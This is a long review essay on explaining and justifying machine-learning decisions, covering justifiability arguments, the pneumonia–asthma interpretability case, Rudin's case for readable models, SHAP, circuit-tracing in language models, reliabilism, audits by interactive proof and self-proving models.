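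The best defence of requiring justifications is that the conflict over norms exists anyway. A hospital that installs a model without discussing norms still ends up favouring some patients over others. If it has to justify the model's outputs, it must at least say which norm it chose, and critics can then challenge that choice. This is a fair answer, but it means a justifiability requirement can achieve less. Someone may receive a clear and honest justification, reject the principle behind it, and have no further argument to appeal to.

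### Reasons for almost anything

A clever enough defender can find a respectable reason for most decisions. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it favours local applicants to support the local economy, but this reason may conceal a wish to keep out poorer or ethnic-minority candidates.

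Savulescu and his co-author argue that any attempt to defend a wrong decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert may catch. Another of their examples shows the limits of this argument. A bank refuses a loan to Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, because his score is below 720, but it refuses white applicants in similar circumstances only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so the letter explaining Sam's refusal contains no error for an expert to find. Someone could detect the wrong only by comparing his letter with those sent to white applicants.

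Their remedy is for banks to audit the stated reasons regularly and check that they are consistent across cases. This would catch Sam's bank if it keeps a record of its reasons and lets somebody compare them. It might not catch the company with the neighbourhood rule, which applies its pretext consistently to everyone. An investigator would have to challenge that company's reason itself, for example by asking whether hiring from one rich district helps the local economy.

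Babic and colleagues accept that organisations can invent justifications, but they value the requirement partly because it forces the decision-maker to commit to a statement others can examine. A separate dispute is whether a sound reason is enough when the model's output actually depended on something else.

### If the proper grounds are known, why train a model?

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) agrees with much of what defenders of justifiability say. He argues that the need for reasons depends on the decision, not on who makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but accepts "I don't know" when she suddenly starts dancing. Refusing a loan, like hitting a sibling, requires reasons, whether a clerk or a program does it.

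But he concludes that nobody should use machine learning for such decisions. His argument is a catch-22:

1. If a decision requires an explanation, a person must be able to check that the considerations behind it were acceptable.
2. She can check this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable.
3. If people know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
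4. So they have no need for a learned model.

Babic and colleagues dispute the third step. A law school might agree that only college grades and an admissions test should count, and still not know which combination of the two picks out the most talented students, but it can learn the weights from data. Similarly, the bank's staff could decide in advance that income and missed payments are proper grounds for refusing a loan, but they needed data on past loans to learn how much each should count in the formula.

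The reply rebuts the claim that learned models are redundant, but it gives less support to unreadable models, the kind Babic and colleagues set out to defend. The law school's model has two inputs, so the school could plot its score for every combination of grades and test results on a single chart that anyone could read.

Medical images make a better counterexample to Robbins. A radiologist may know that the size and outline of a growth are proper grounds for a diagnosis, yet be unable to write a program that finds them among millions of pixels. A learned model is useful there even though the proper grounds are known. But she can no longer tell from the list of inputs whether the model uses those grounds, so the check in Robbins's first step becomes much harder.

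Babic and colleagues describe justifiability as a way of doing what Robbins suggests, but he asks for the considerations that contributed to the result, which matter less to them. He imagines a chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced, and it happens to be the best one. The move is justified, but nobody should take that player's advice on the next one. If software labels someone a dangerous criminal because of his race, Robbins would also want the judge to know this and reject the label, even if the man is dangerous. Babic and colleagues can answer the chess case, because they require a model to be reliable and the player would soon lose some games. Their reliability condition doesn't settle the criminal case, since a model that uses race could still be right most of the time.

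### Who would write all the justifications?

Babic and colleagues think people should do the moral reasoning. They argue that no amount of descriptive data can determine which ethical principle to adopt. They criticise the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which participants chose whom a self-driving car should spare, because the researchers tried to draw moral conclusions from the most popular choices. Majorities can be wrong, as they have been about slavery.

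This is an odd view for Savulescu to hold, because he also co-wrote the proposal for a second model that writes justifications. The two views are compatible if the model only drafts an argument and a person decides whether it is good. Susan still has to judge whether the importance of meals outweighs a few more years of life for Dave. But then the person's time limits how many decisions an organisation can justify. If each request took half an hour, a French department with 1,000 requests would need 500 hours to answer them properly.

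Babic and colleagues would limit the burden on organisations by varying when they must justify decisions. They see no sense in justifying each prediction of a high-speed trading system. They think decisions that ration medical care or award government contracts should come with reasons, perhaps as a matter of right. For many decisions in between, people would have to apply for a justification.

An organisation can save more effort by justifying a rule once and then checking that each decision follows it. The bank could do this with its lending policy. A transplant service would find it harder, because its principles conflict and someone has to weigh them again for unusual patients.

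Institutions may be tempted to automate the wording of a justification and leave out the reasoning. Babic and colleagues list several purposes that a justification can serve, including checking the decision-maker's power, making a society reconsider its rules, and showing respect to the person who loses out. They reject another purpose, which is to placate people and suppress criticism. A standard letter that a university drafted before reading the appeal is easy to send to everyone, but it is more likely to serve the rejected purpose than any of the others.

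## The case for asking what the model has learned

Babic and colleagues would trust a reliable model whose use is justifiable, even if nobody understood it. The main argument for interpretability is that a model can look reliable on past data because it has learned a relationship that will no longer hold once people act on its outputs. People who see only the outputs may not discover this until the model has harmed someone.

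### The pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

The researchers compared several methods on the records of past patients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which produces formulas like the bank's. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Another method produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but readable. One rule assigned a lower risk of dying from pneumonia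 to patients with a history of asthma.

The pattern was real, because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the records described what happened after treatment, while the hospital wanted the model to help decide who should get treatment. If doctors had followed its predictions, they would have been more likely to send asthma patients home. Without intensive care, those patients would have been in much more danger than average.

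The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to repair it, such as deleting the asthma input or retraining without asthma patients. They still kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial, because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

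An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk would have been right. Correcting the asthma weight would probably have slightly lowered the model's score on those records. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

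The case is slightly weaker than it sounds. Nobody looked inside the neural networks, and no hospital used them, so the harm is hypothetical. A doctor who already suspected a problem with asthma could also have found it in any of the models by changing that input and watching the predicted risk fall. With a readable model, the doctor could find the problem without suspecting it first.

### What makes an interpretation good

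Murdoch and colleagues propose three standards for judging an interpretation. The first, predictive accuracy, is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. If it captures them badly, an interpretation of the model is unlikely to be true of the data. High average accuracy is not enough, because the errors may fall mostly on one group. The second, descriptive accuracy, is how well the interpretation matches what the model has learned. The third is the interpretation's relevance to a particular audience.

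Analysts often have to trade predictive accuracy against descriptive accuracy, especially on complex data such as images. Murdoch and colleagues base this choice on relevance. Someone checking a model for discrimination may care most about descriptive accuracy, while an engineer may interpret a model only to find inputs that improve its predictive accuracy.

The asthma rule does well on all three standards if predictive accuracy means accuracy on held-back records. It fitted those records, anyone could read it exactly, and it mattered a great deal to doctors. But the records came from patients whom doctors had already treated. Predictive accuracy therefore has to be judged for the situation where people will use the model, and test data from that situation may not exist. Collecting such data would mean withholding intensive care from asthma patients, which would usually be unethical.

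### Reading an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a type of readable model called a generalized additive model:

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

The loan formula is the simplest case, where every *f* is a straight line. Here each *f* can take any shape, and the researchers drew each one as a graph. They also added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and drew those as heat maps. They shifted every graph so that its average over the training patients was zero, so a value above zero raises a patient's risk above the baseline and a value below zero lowers it.

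The baseline is a log-odds of about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. The age graph is flat at −0.27 for patients under 50 and reaches about +0.35 at age 86. For a patient whose other terms are all zero, the risk is about 8% at age 40 and 14% at age 86. A doctor can compare each graph with medical knowledge.

The asthma term was below zero again. So were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was so oddly shaped that they checked the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because the dataset stored every normal rate as 0.

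This readable model was also the most accurate of the five they compared, with an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees. According to an abstract for a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it was as accurate as the best of the 1990s neural networks. With the newer method, the original researchers would not have had to give up some accuracy to get a model they could read.

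Models get harder to read as they grow. The same team built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. They picked three patients and examined only the six terms that added most to each one's risk. This is a good way to understand one patient's prediction, but a reviewer who used only this method could miss a dangerous term that affects other people. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) point out in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that even transparent models become hard to understand when they have too many variables or rules.

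### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to unreadable ones. Her first argument concerns surrogates, which are simpler models used to explain the original. If a surrogate agreed with the original in every case, nobody would need the original, so any surrogate used alongside it must be wrong in some cases. A surrogate that agrees 90% of the time misrepresents the original in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

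A surrogate can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race affected the linear model's predictions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could matter in the surrogate even if COMPAS never used it.

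The dilemma doesn't cover every post hoc method, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Rudin separately criticises incomplete explanations, using the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. She shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A user who saw only the first might think it explained why the network recognised a dog.

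Her other main claim is that readable models need not be less accurate. She limits this mostly to data with meaningful columns, such as age or debt, where she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

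COMPAS is her best-known example. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County in Florida it is about as accurate as three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Using fewer factors also reduces the risk of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms that record only age, sex and prior offences.

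However, this example is partly about secrecy. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean either tool is accurate enough to influence whether someone goes to jail.

An algorithm found the three rules by choosing the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

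With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but the algorithm took less than a minute on the Florida data. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computing and more expert time. She thinks this extra burden is small compared with the consequences of a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

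She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an unreadable model when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would make organisations report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker version has a practical advantage, because people could learn from the reports how often the trade-off between accuracy and readability, which she calls a myth, occurs.

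Rudin overstates one of her medical examples. A neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the type of machine, not the patient. She writes that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explainable one. But the researchers who built the network did notice it, so analysts can sometimes find such faults in models that nobody can read directly.

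### Dividing a score among its inputs

Post hoc attribution methods such as SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs. SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory, which Babic and colleagues explain with a shared taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice calls the taxi, her ride costs 10 dollars and Bob adds 10 by joining. If Bob calls it, his ride costs 15 dollars and Alice adds 5 by joining. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is 7.50 dollars and Bob's is 12.50.

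For a model, the inputs take the place of the passengers. The analyst starts from a typical applicant, replaces the typical values with the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the score. She then averages each input's effect over all possible orders of replacement.

Suppose the bank's applicants on average earn 40,000 euros and have missed 0.5 payments, and 20% of them live in postcode group 1. The baseline is then −2.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = −2.7. The refused applicant differs from this baseline as follows.

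| Input | Her value | Average | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (10,000 euros) | 3 | 4 | −0.3 × (3 − 4) | +0.3 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) | +1.2 |
| Postcode group | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) | +0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.9, which takes the score from −2.7 to the applicant's −0.8. The order of replacement makes no difference here, because each input has a separate term. In a complex model, an input's effect can depend on the others, so the order matters. The pneumonia data has 46 inputs and therefore more than 10^57 orders, so SHAP has to approximate.

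Shapley values are easy to misread. The postcode contribution depends on where other applicants live. If 90% of them lived in group 1, it would shrink from 0.4 to 0.05, even though the model and the applicant were the same. Missed payments contribute three times as much as the postcode, so a letter that gave only the largest contribution would leave out the postcode, which the bank's policy forbids.

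### Tracing the steps inside a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With attribution, an analyst can estimate which words in a prompt affected the next token, but not what the model did with them. She can't easily work that out from the model's neurons either, because a typical neuron is active for many unrelated things.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, get around this by building a partial imitation of the model. They trained a replacement for some components of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight public model. The replacement consists of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match a concept that people recognise. The researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they draw a graph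 of the active features and how strongly each one affects the others and the output.

In one experiment, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A direct path also led from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

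The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model used an intermediate step for the state.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The replacement model leaves gaps, and it does not explain the original model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added an explanation of those patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that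 someone using their method to look for dangerous behaviour would have a significant chance of missing it.

Researchers at OpenAI tried to train a language model that would be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the model's weights to zero during training, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. They trained it on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance.

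One task was to close a list in Python. A plain list needs one closing bracket, while a list inside another list needs two. The researchers found that the model decides in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a few channels that work as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, averages the detectors' signal over all the text so far.
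3. A second attention head responds only if this average is high enough, and the model then writes two closing brackets.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, and one bracket averages 0.1. But two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so a long nested list looks less nested than a short plain one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with a single bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

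As in the asthma case, the model had learned a shortcut that works on typical examples and fails elsewhere. A tester could have found the fault by trying long lists, but the researchers knew to try them because they had read the circuit.

The method is far from working on leading systems. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and say that these models will probably never match the best ones. Interpreting a circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team chose the three circuits it studied closely because those circuits looked simple. The researchers also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that nobody can describe simply.

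In a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much of such a model people can read without choosing a task first. They set each weight in a sample to zero individually and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A separate language model then wrote a short description of those places for each weight. A weight passed if restoring it only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably, as did about 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Even for the weights that passed, the description covers when a weight matters but not everything it does.

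### Text and images

Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns, so it doesn't answer Babic and colleagues' objection about text and images. They suggest that the prospects for interpretability depend on whether a few numbers can summarise the data well. Often they can, but those numbers are difficult to find.

Rudin says developers can build some forms of readability into image models without losing accuracy. For language models, the computing requirements that Gao and colleagues report currently support the objection. Rudin's rule would allow an unreadable language model wherever no readable one performs as well, so people who want to know what such a model has learned have to rely on post hoc methods that cover only part of it. The objection is much weaker for credit scores or pneumonia risk, where readable models already perform as well as unreadable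 ones.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The five pneumonia models had AUCs within 0.015 of one another, but models that perform so similarly can still rely on different relationships. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing inputs and retraining their model would change some of the remaining graphs. An analyst who reads one model might therefore draw a conclusion that conflicts with an equally accurate model.

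Murdoch and colleagues give an example from a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions. Harvard's own research office found a coefficient of −0.418 for Asian applicants who were not from low-income families, which multiplies their odds of admission by about 0.66. The plaintiffs' expert built on this analysis and concluded that Harvard used race unfairly. Harvard's expert included other variables, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. Murdoch and colleagues regard both sides' analyses as flawed because such analyses can establish association at best.

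This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world from a model. Murdoch and colleagues also apply their warning about unstable weights to the choice of model. They cite a study of macaque vision in which researchers fitted 18 models to the responses of brain cells and looked for image patterns on which the models agreed.

Disagreement between models matters less to someone auditing a particular model. A hospital about to use a model needs to know how that model will affect asthma patients, whatever another model might have learned. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. The rules, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned that asthma lowers risk, because the pattern was in the records.

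### Neither a cause nor a reason

The patients with asthma survived pneumonia because of the care they received, not because asthma protected them, but the model recorded only that asthma and survival went together. Caruana and colleagues warn that people may be tempted to treat such relationships as causes when they can read the model. They saw the predicted risk jump at ages 67 and 86, and could not tell whether this came from retirement, different treatment of the very old, or chance.

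A reader needs outside knowledge to recognise a bad relationship. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But doctors might also accept a false relationship that sounds sensible, or delete a true one that surprises them.

Doctors also need outside knowledge to repair the model. Removing the asthma term gives asthma patients an average risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls this a conservative edit, since their risk should arguably be above average. Caruana and colleagues would also let an expert redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes adding an input closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the model would probably learn that asthma by itself increases the risk. Each repair could give the same patient a different score, and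 doctors can't tell from the model which score is right. Even with the right score, the hospital would have to decide how high a patient's risk must be before it admits her.

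## The case for relying on tests and checkable outputs

Babic and colleagues want moral reasons for a model's decisions, and Rudin wants models that people can read. Other writers think neither is necessary if there is another way to show that the outputs are right. One way is to test the system on many cases and rely on its track record. Another, which works for some problems, is to have the system supply evidence with each output so that a simple program can check it.

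### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London defended reliance on a track record in 2019. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his argument before criticising it. Doctors have often had no theory of why a treatment worked, and people in general are poor at explaining their decisions, so London sees no reason to hold software to a higher standard. Where nobody understands the underlying causes, a hospital that gives up accuracy for an explainable model will miss diseases in some patients and send others for needless tests. Because doctors have a duty to prevent those harms, they should choose the more accurate model.

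This argument applies only when the unreadable model is more accurate. Buijsman notes that empirical studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In Caruana and colleagues' comparison of five models on pneumonia records, the readable model was the most accurate.

The comparison with drugs is a good argument only for using models that have passed something like a clinical trial, which is a much stricter requirement than a good score on old data. Babic and colleagues, who also make the comparison, say that people trust a drug because it has gone through large clinical trials and because they believe the regulator wants to protect patients. In a typical trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare the results. An accuracy test on stored records is weaker evidence, because nobody acts on the predictions. The pneumonia networks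 of the 1990s did well on such a test, but a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have exposed the asthma fault. A drug's formula also stays the same after approval, whereas a supplier can retrain a model every month.

### Reliability as a justification

The general idea behind London's argument is reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a cup on the table even if she knows nothing about optics.

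Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result computational reliabilism. In 2021, Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. In their example, a doctor is justified in trusting a system's recommended chemotherapy dose if the system is reliable, even though she can't see how it chose the dose. They say their view is an unusual solution to the problem of unreadable models because "it makes no attempts to solve it".

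Reliability in their sense requires more than a high test score. In a 2024 statement of the view, Durán also counts formal methods, expert competence, and how people specify, code and maintain the algorithm. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test, but it would still count as unreliable because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

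This broader definition makes the view more plausible but also brings it closer to the case for interpretability. Experts can reject the face program because they know its only input is a face. To judge a network by the same standard when its input is thousands of entries from a health record, they would have to find out something about what it has learned.

Krishnan (2020) doubts that the reasons people give for demanding explanations succeed. Some people say that decision-makers need explanations to be justified in accepting an output, and she gives the reliabilist answer. Others worry that an unreadable model may discriminate. She replies that people can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups and can reduce it with techniques that don't require understanding the model. The bank, for instance, could discover that it refuses more applicants from postcode group 1 just by counting refusals,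 but it would need a norm to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

Smart and co-authors raised a similar objection in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020). They argue that reliability may justify believing a model's output, but that some uses of the output also need a moral justification. In those cases, the model needs robust human procedures around it.

A reliabilist could answer that a good enough procedure justifies the decisions it produces. Buijsman connects this answer with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. A verdict is then justified if the court followed the procedure, even if the verdict is wrong. By the same reasoning, the outputs of a sufficiently accurate model would be justified even when they are mistaken.

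The comparison with trials is a poor one for the person being judged. An innocent defendant can use a lawyer, evidence and appeals to show that her case is one of the mistakes, but an applicant who learns that the bank's model is 95% accurate has no such chance. Buijsman's main objection is instead that people often follow or ignore a model's advice at the wrong times, so an accurate model may not lead to accurate decisions.

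### When the average misleads

Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases, but only 60% of the time for a group that makes up 400 of every 10,000 people. For every 10,000 people, the model makes 500 mistakes, and 160 of them concern this group. It makes the other 340 on the remaining 9,600 people, for whom it is about 96.5% accurate. So 4% of the people suffer 32% of the mistakes. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, the model does only slightly better than a coin toss for members of the group, and the advertised 95% would badly mislead them.

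Publishing the accuracy for each group is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of data. A random test of 1,000 cases would include about 40 members of the group, and the 95% margin of error on their accuracy would be about 15 percentage points either way. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the tester would need about 370 members, which she could get by drawing more than 9,000 cases at random or by seeking out people in the group.

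Anyone testing a model's accuracy for a group also has to think of that group in advance. A loan applicant may be 29, self-employed and new to the country, and the model's accuracy may differ for each of these descriptions and each combination of them. The more closely a group resembles the applicant, the fewer past cases it contains, until it contains only her and there are no past cases to check. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

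Defenders of testing can fairly reply that reading the model may not help her either. The loan formula is easy to read, but it doesn't mention employment, so only a test would reveal that the bank's estimates are inaccurate for self-employed people.

### Making the developer do most of the work

Someone also has to check the developer's published figures. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, work out how an auditor can do this cheaply when she doesn't trust the developer. If she wants to detect errors in a claimed accuracy that are larger than some margin *g*, she would need to judge roughly 1/*g*² outputs on her own. The simplest of their procedures shifts most of that work to the developer:

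1. The auditor draws about 1/*g*² random cases and sends them to the developer.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and returns a list that marks each output as right or wrong.
3. The auditor checks that the list agrees with the claimed accuracy.
4. She picks about 1/*g* of the cases at random and judges those outputs herself.

The developer must commit to its list of marked outputs before learning which entries the auditor will check. If it has exaggerated by more than *g*, it has to mark at least about that share of the outputs falsely, or the list will contradict its claim. For a margin of 2 percentage points, each spot check has about a 2% chance of hitting a false entry, so 150 spot checks have less than a 5% chance of finding none. Judging the whole sample would take thousands of evaluations.

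The same procedure works for error rates in particular groups, but auditing rare groups takes more data because the auditor has to estimate everything more precisely. She can collect less data by using a program that generates artificial cases, but her result then holds only for the artificial population, which can differ from the real one in ways that matter most for small groups. If the probability of every event differs by at most 1 percentage point between the two populations, the overall accuracy can be off by at most 1 point. For a group that makes up 4% of the artificial cases, Couteau and colleagues' bound allows an error of up to 67 points. The result also stops applying once the developer changes the model.

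### A certificate for one answer

Even a careful audit of a system's average performance does not establish that a particular output is correct. For some problems, the system can also supply a certificate, extra evidence that lets a user confirm with a simple procedure that an individual output is correct.

Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. A program outputs 21 and adds the numbers 7 and −3 as a certificate. The user does two short calculations:

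- 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21
- 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 3234 − 3213 = 21

Dividing 462 and 1071 by 21 leaves no remainder, so 21 is a common divisor. No larger number divides both, because any common divisor must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071, which is 21.

No program can pass this check with a wrong answer. If a program output 7, which also divides both numbers, it would need to supply integers x and y such that 462x + 1071y = 7. No such integers exist, because 462x + 1071y is always a multiple of 21.

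The user doesn't need to know how the program found 21 or how often it gets other problems right. She could even use a program that is wrong most of the time, as long as she throws away every answer that fails the check. The school timetable works in much the same way, except that it needs no additional evidence.

### Training models to supply proofs

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) ask whether a learned model can produce certificates for its own answers. They imagine Bob, a student who gives a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell from that score whether 42 is right. He could ask for an explanation in words, but the model might produce a persuasive one for a wrong answer.

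They propose a "self-proving" model that exchanges messages with a verifier, an ordinary program that people have written for one kind of problem.

1. The model receives an input and outputs an answer.
2. The verifier sends the model a question, and the model outputs a reply. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The verifier accepts or rejects the answer.

The scheme depends on two properties of the verifier, both proved mathematically in advance. Completeness means that, for every input, some series of replies will make the verifier accept the correct answer. Soundness means that, for every input and every possible model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, a small number called the soundness error. This holds even for a model with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the verifier's code. Running the verifier must also take less computation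 than solving the problem from scratch, since otherwise the user might as well solve it herself. The divisor example has a single round, the verifier sends no questions, and *s* is zero.

The model comes with a weaker guarantee. Its verifiability is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, for which the verifier accepts its answer. A model with a verifiability of 96% gives correct answers to at least 96% − *s* of those inputs. This is again an average, so a model could do much worse on a small group of inputs. But users with those inputs would see the verifier reject the model's answers, whereas a member of the 4% group above gets no warning.

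Amit and colleagues developed two ways to train such models. In transcript learning, they collect exchanges that the verifier accepted and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own answers and replies, and the training program adjusts the weights only after the verifier accepts. The second method needs no example proofs, but the model can't start learning unless it already succeeds some of the time.

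They tried both on greatest common divisors, using a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000. In a third version, the training examples also included intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor. They tested on 1,000 pairs of numbers kept out of training.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
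| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Because the soundness error is zero, the verifier rejects every wrong answer, but it also rejects many right ones. With the model trained on plain transcripts, a user would discard about 40% of the answers, nearly all of them correct. With the intermediate steps, she would discard only 4%, about a third of them wrong. The single run of training on verifier feedback took more than a month.

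The experiment shows that the method can work, but nobody needs it for this problem, since Euclid's algorithm finds both the divisor and the certificate without error. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each kind of problem. In theory, their framework covers a wide range of mathematical questions, including any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory. But the theory assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and a real model may never learn to find the proofs.

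Amit and colleagues report that other researchers have since used a version of training on verifier feedback with full-scale language models, in fields from medical reasoning to robotics. Users of those models don't necessarily receive proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that machine-learning researchers have mainly used exchanges between provers and verifiers for training, whereas a self-proving model interacts with the verifier each time someone uses it. If the developer uses a verifier only during training, the user must again rely on the model's track record.

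*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models are also restricted by their reliance on handwritten verifiers. Researchers can train the verifier instead, which might let it handle problems for which nobody knows how to write a check. But unless someone can prove that the trained verifier is sound, users have to judge it by its track record too.

### Machine-written mathematics

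On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many have proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out the definitions and the argument in enough detail for a computer to confirm that the conclusion follows. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

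Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. A Lean check catches this kind of error because the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. For ten earlier results, OpenAI had said that its model formalized every argument in Lean (quoted on the blog thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

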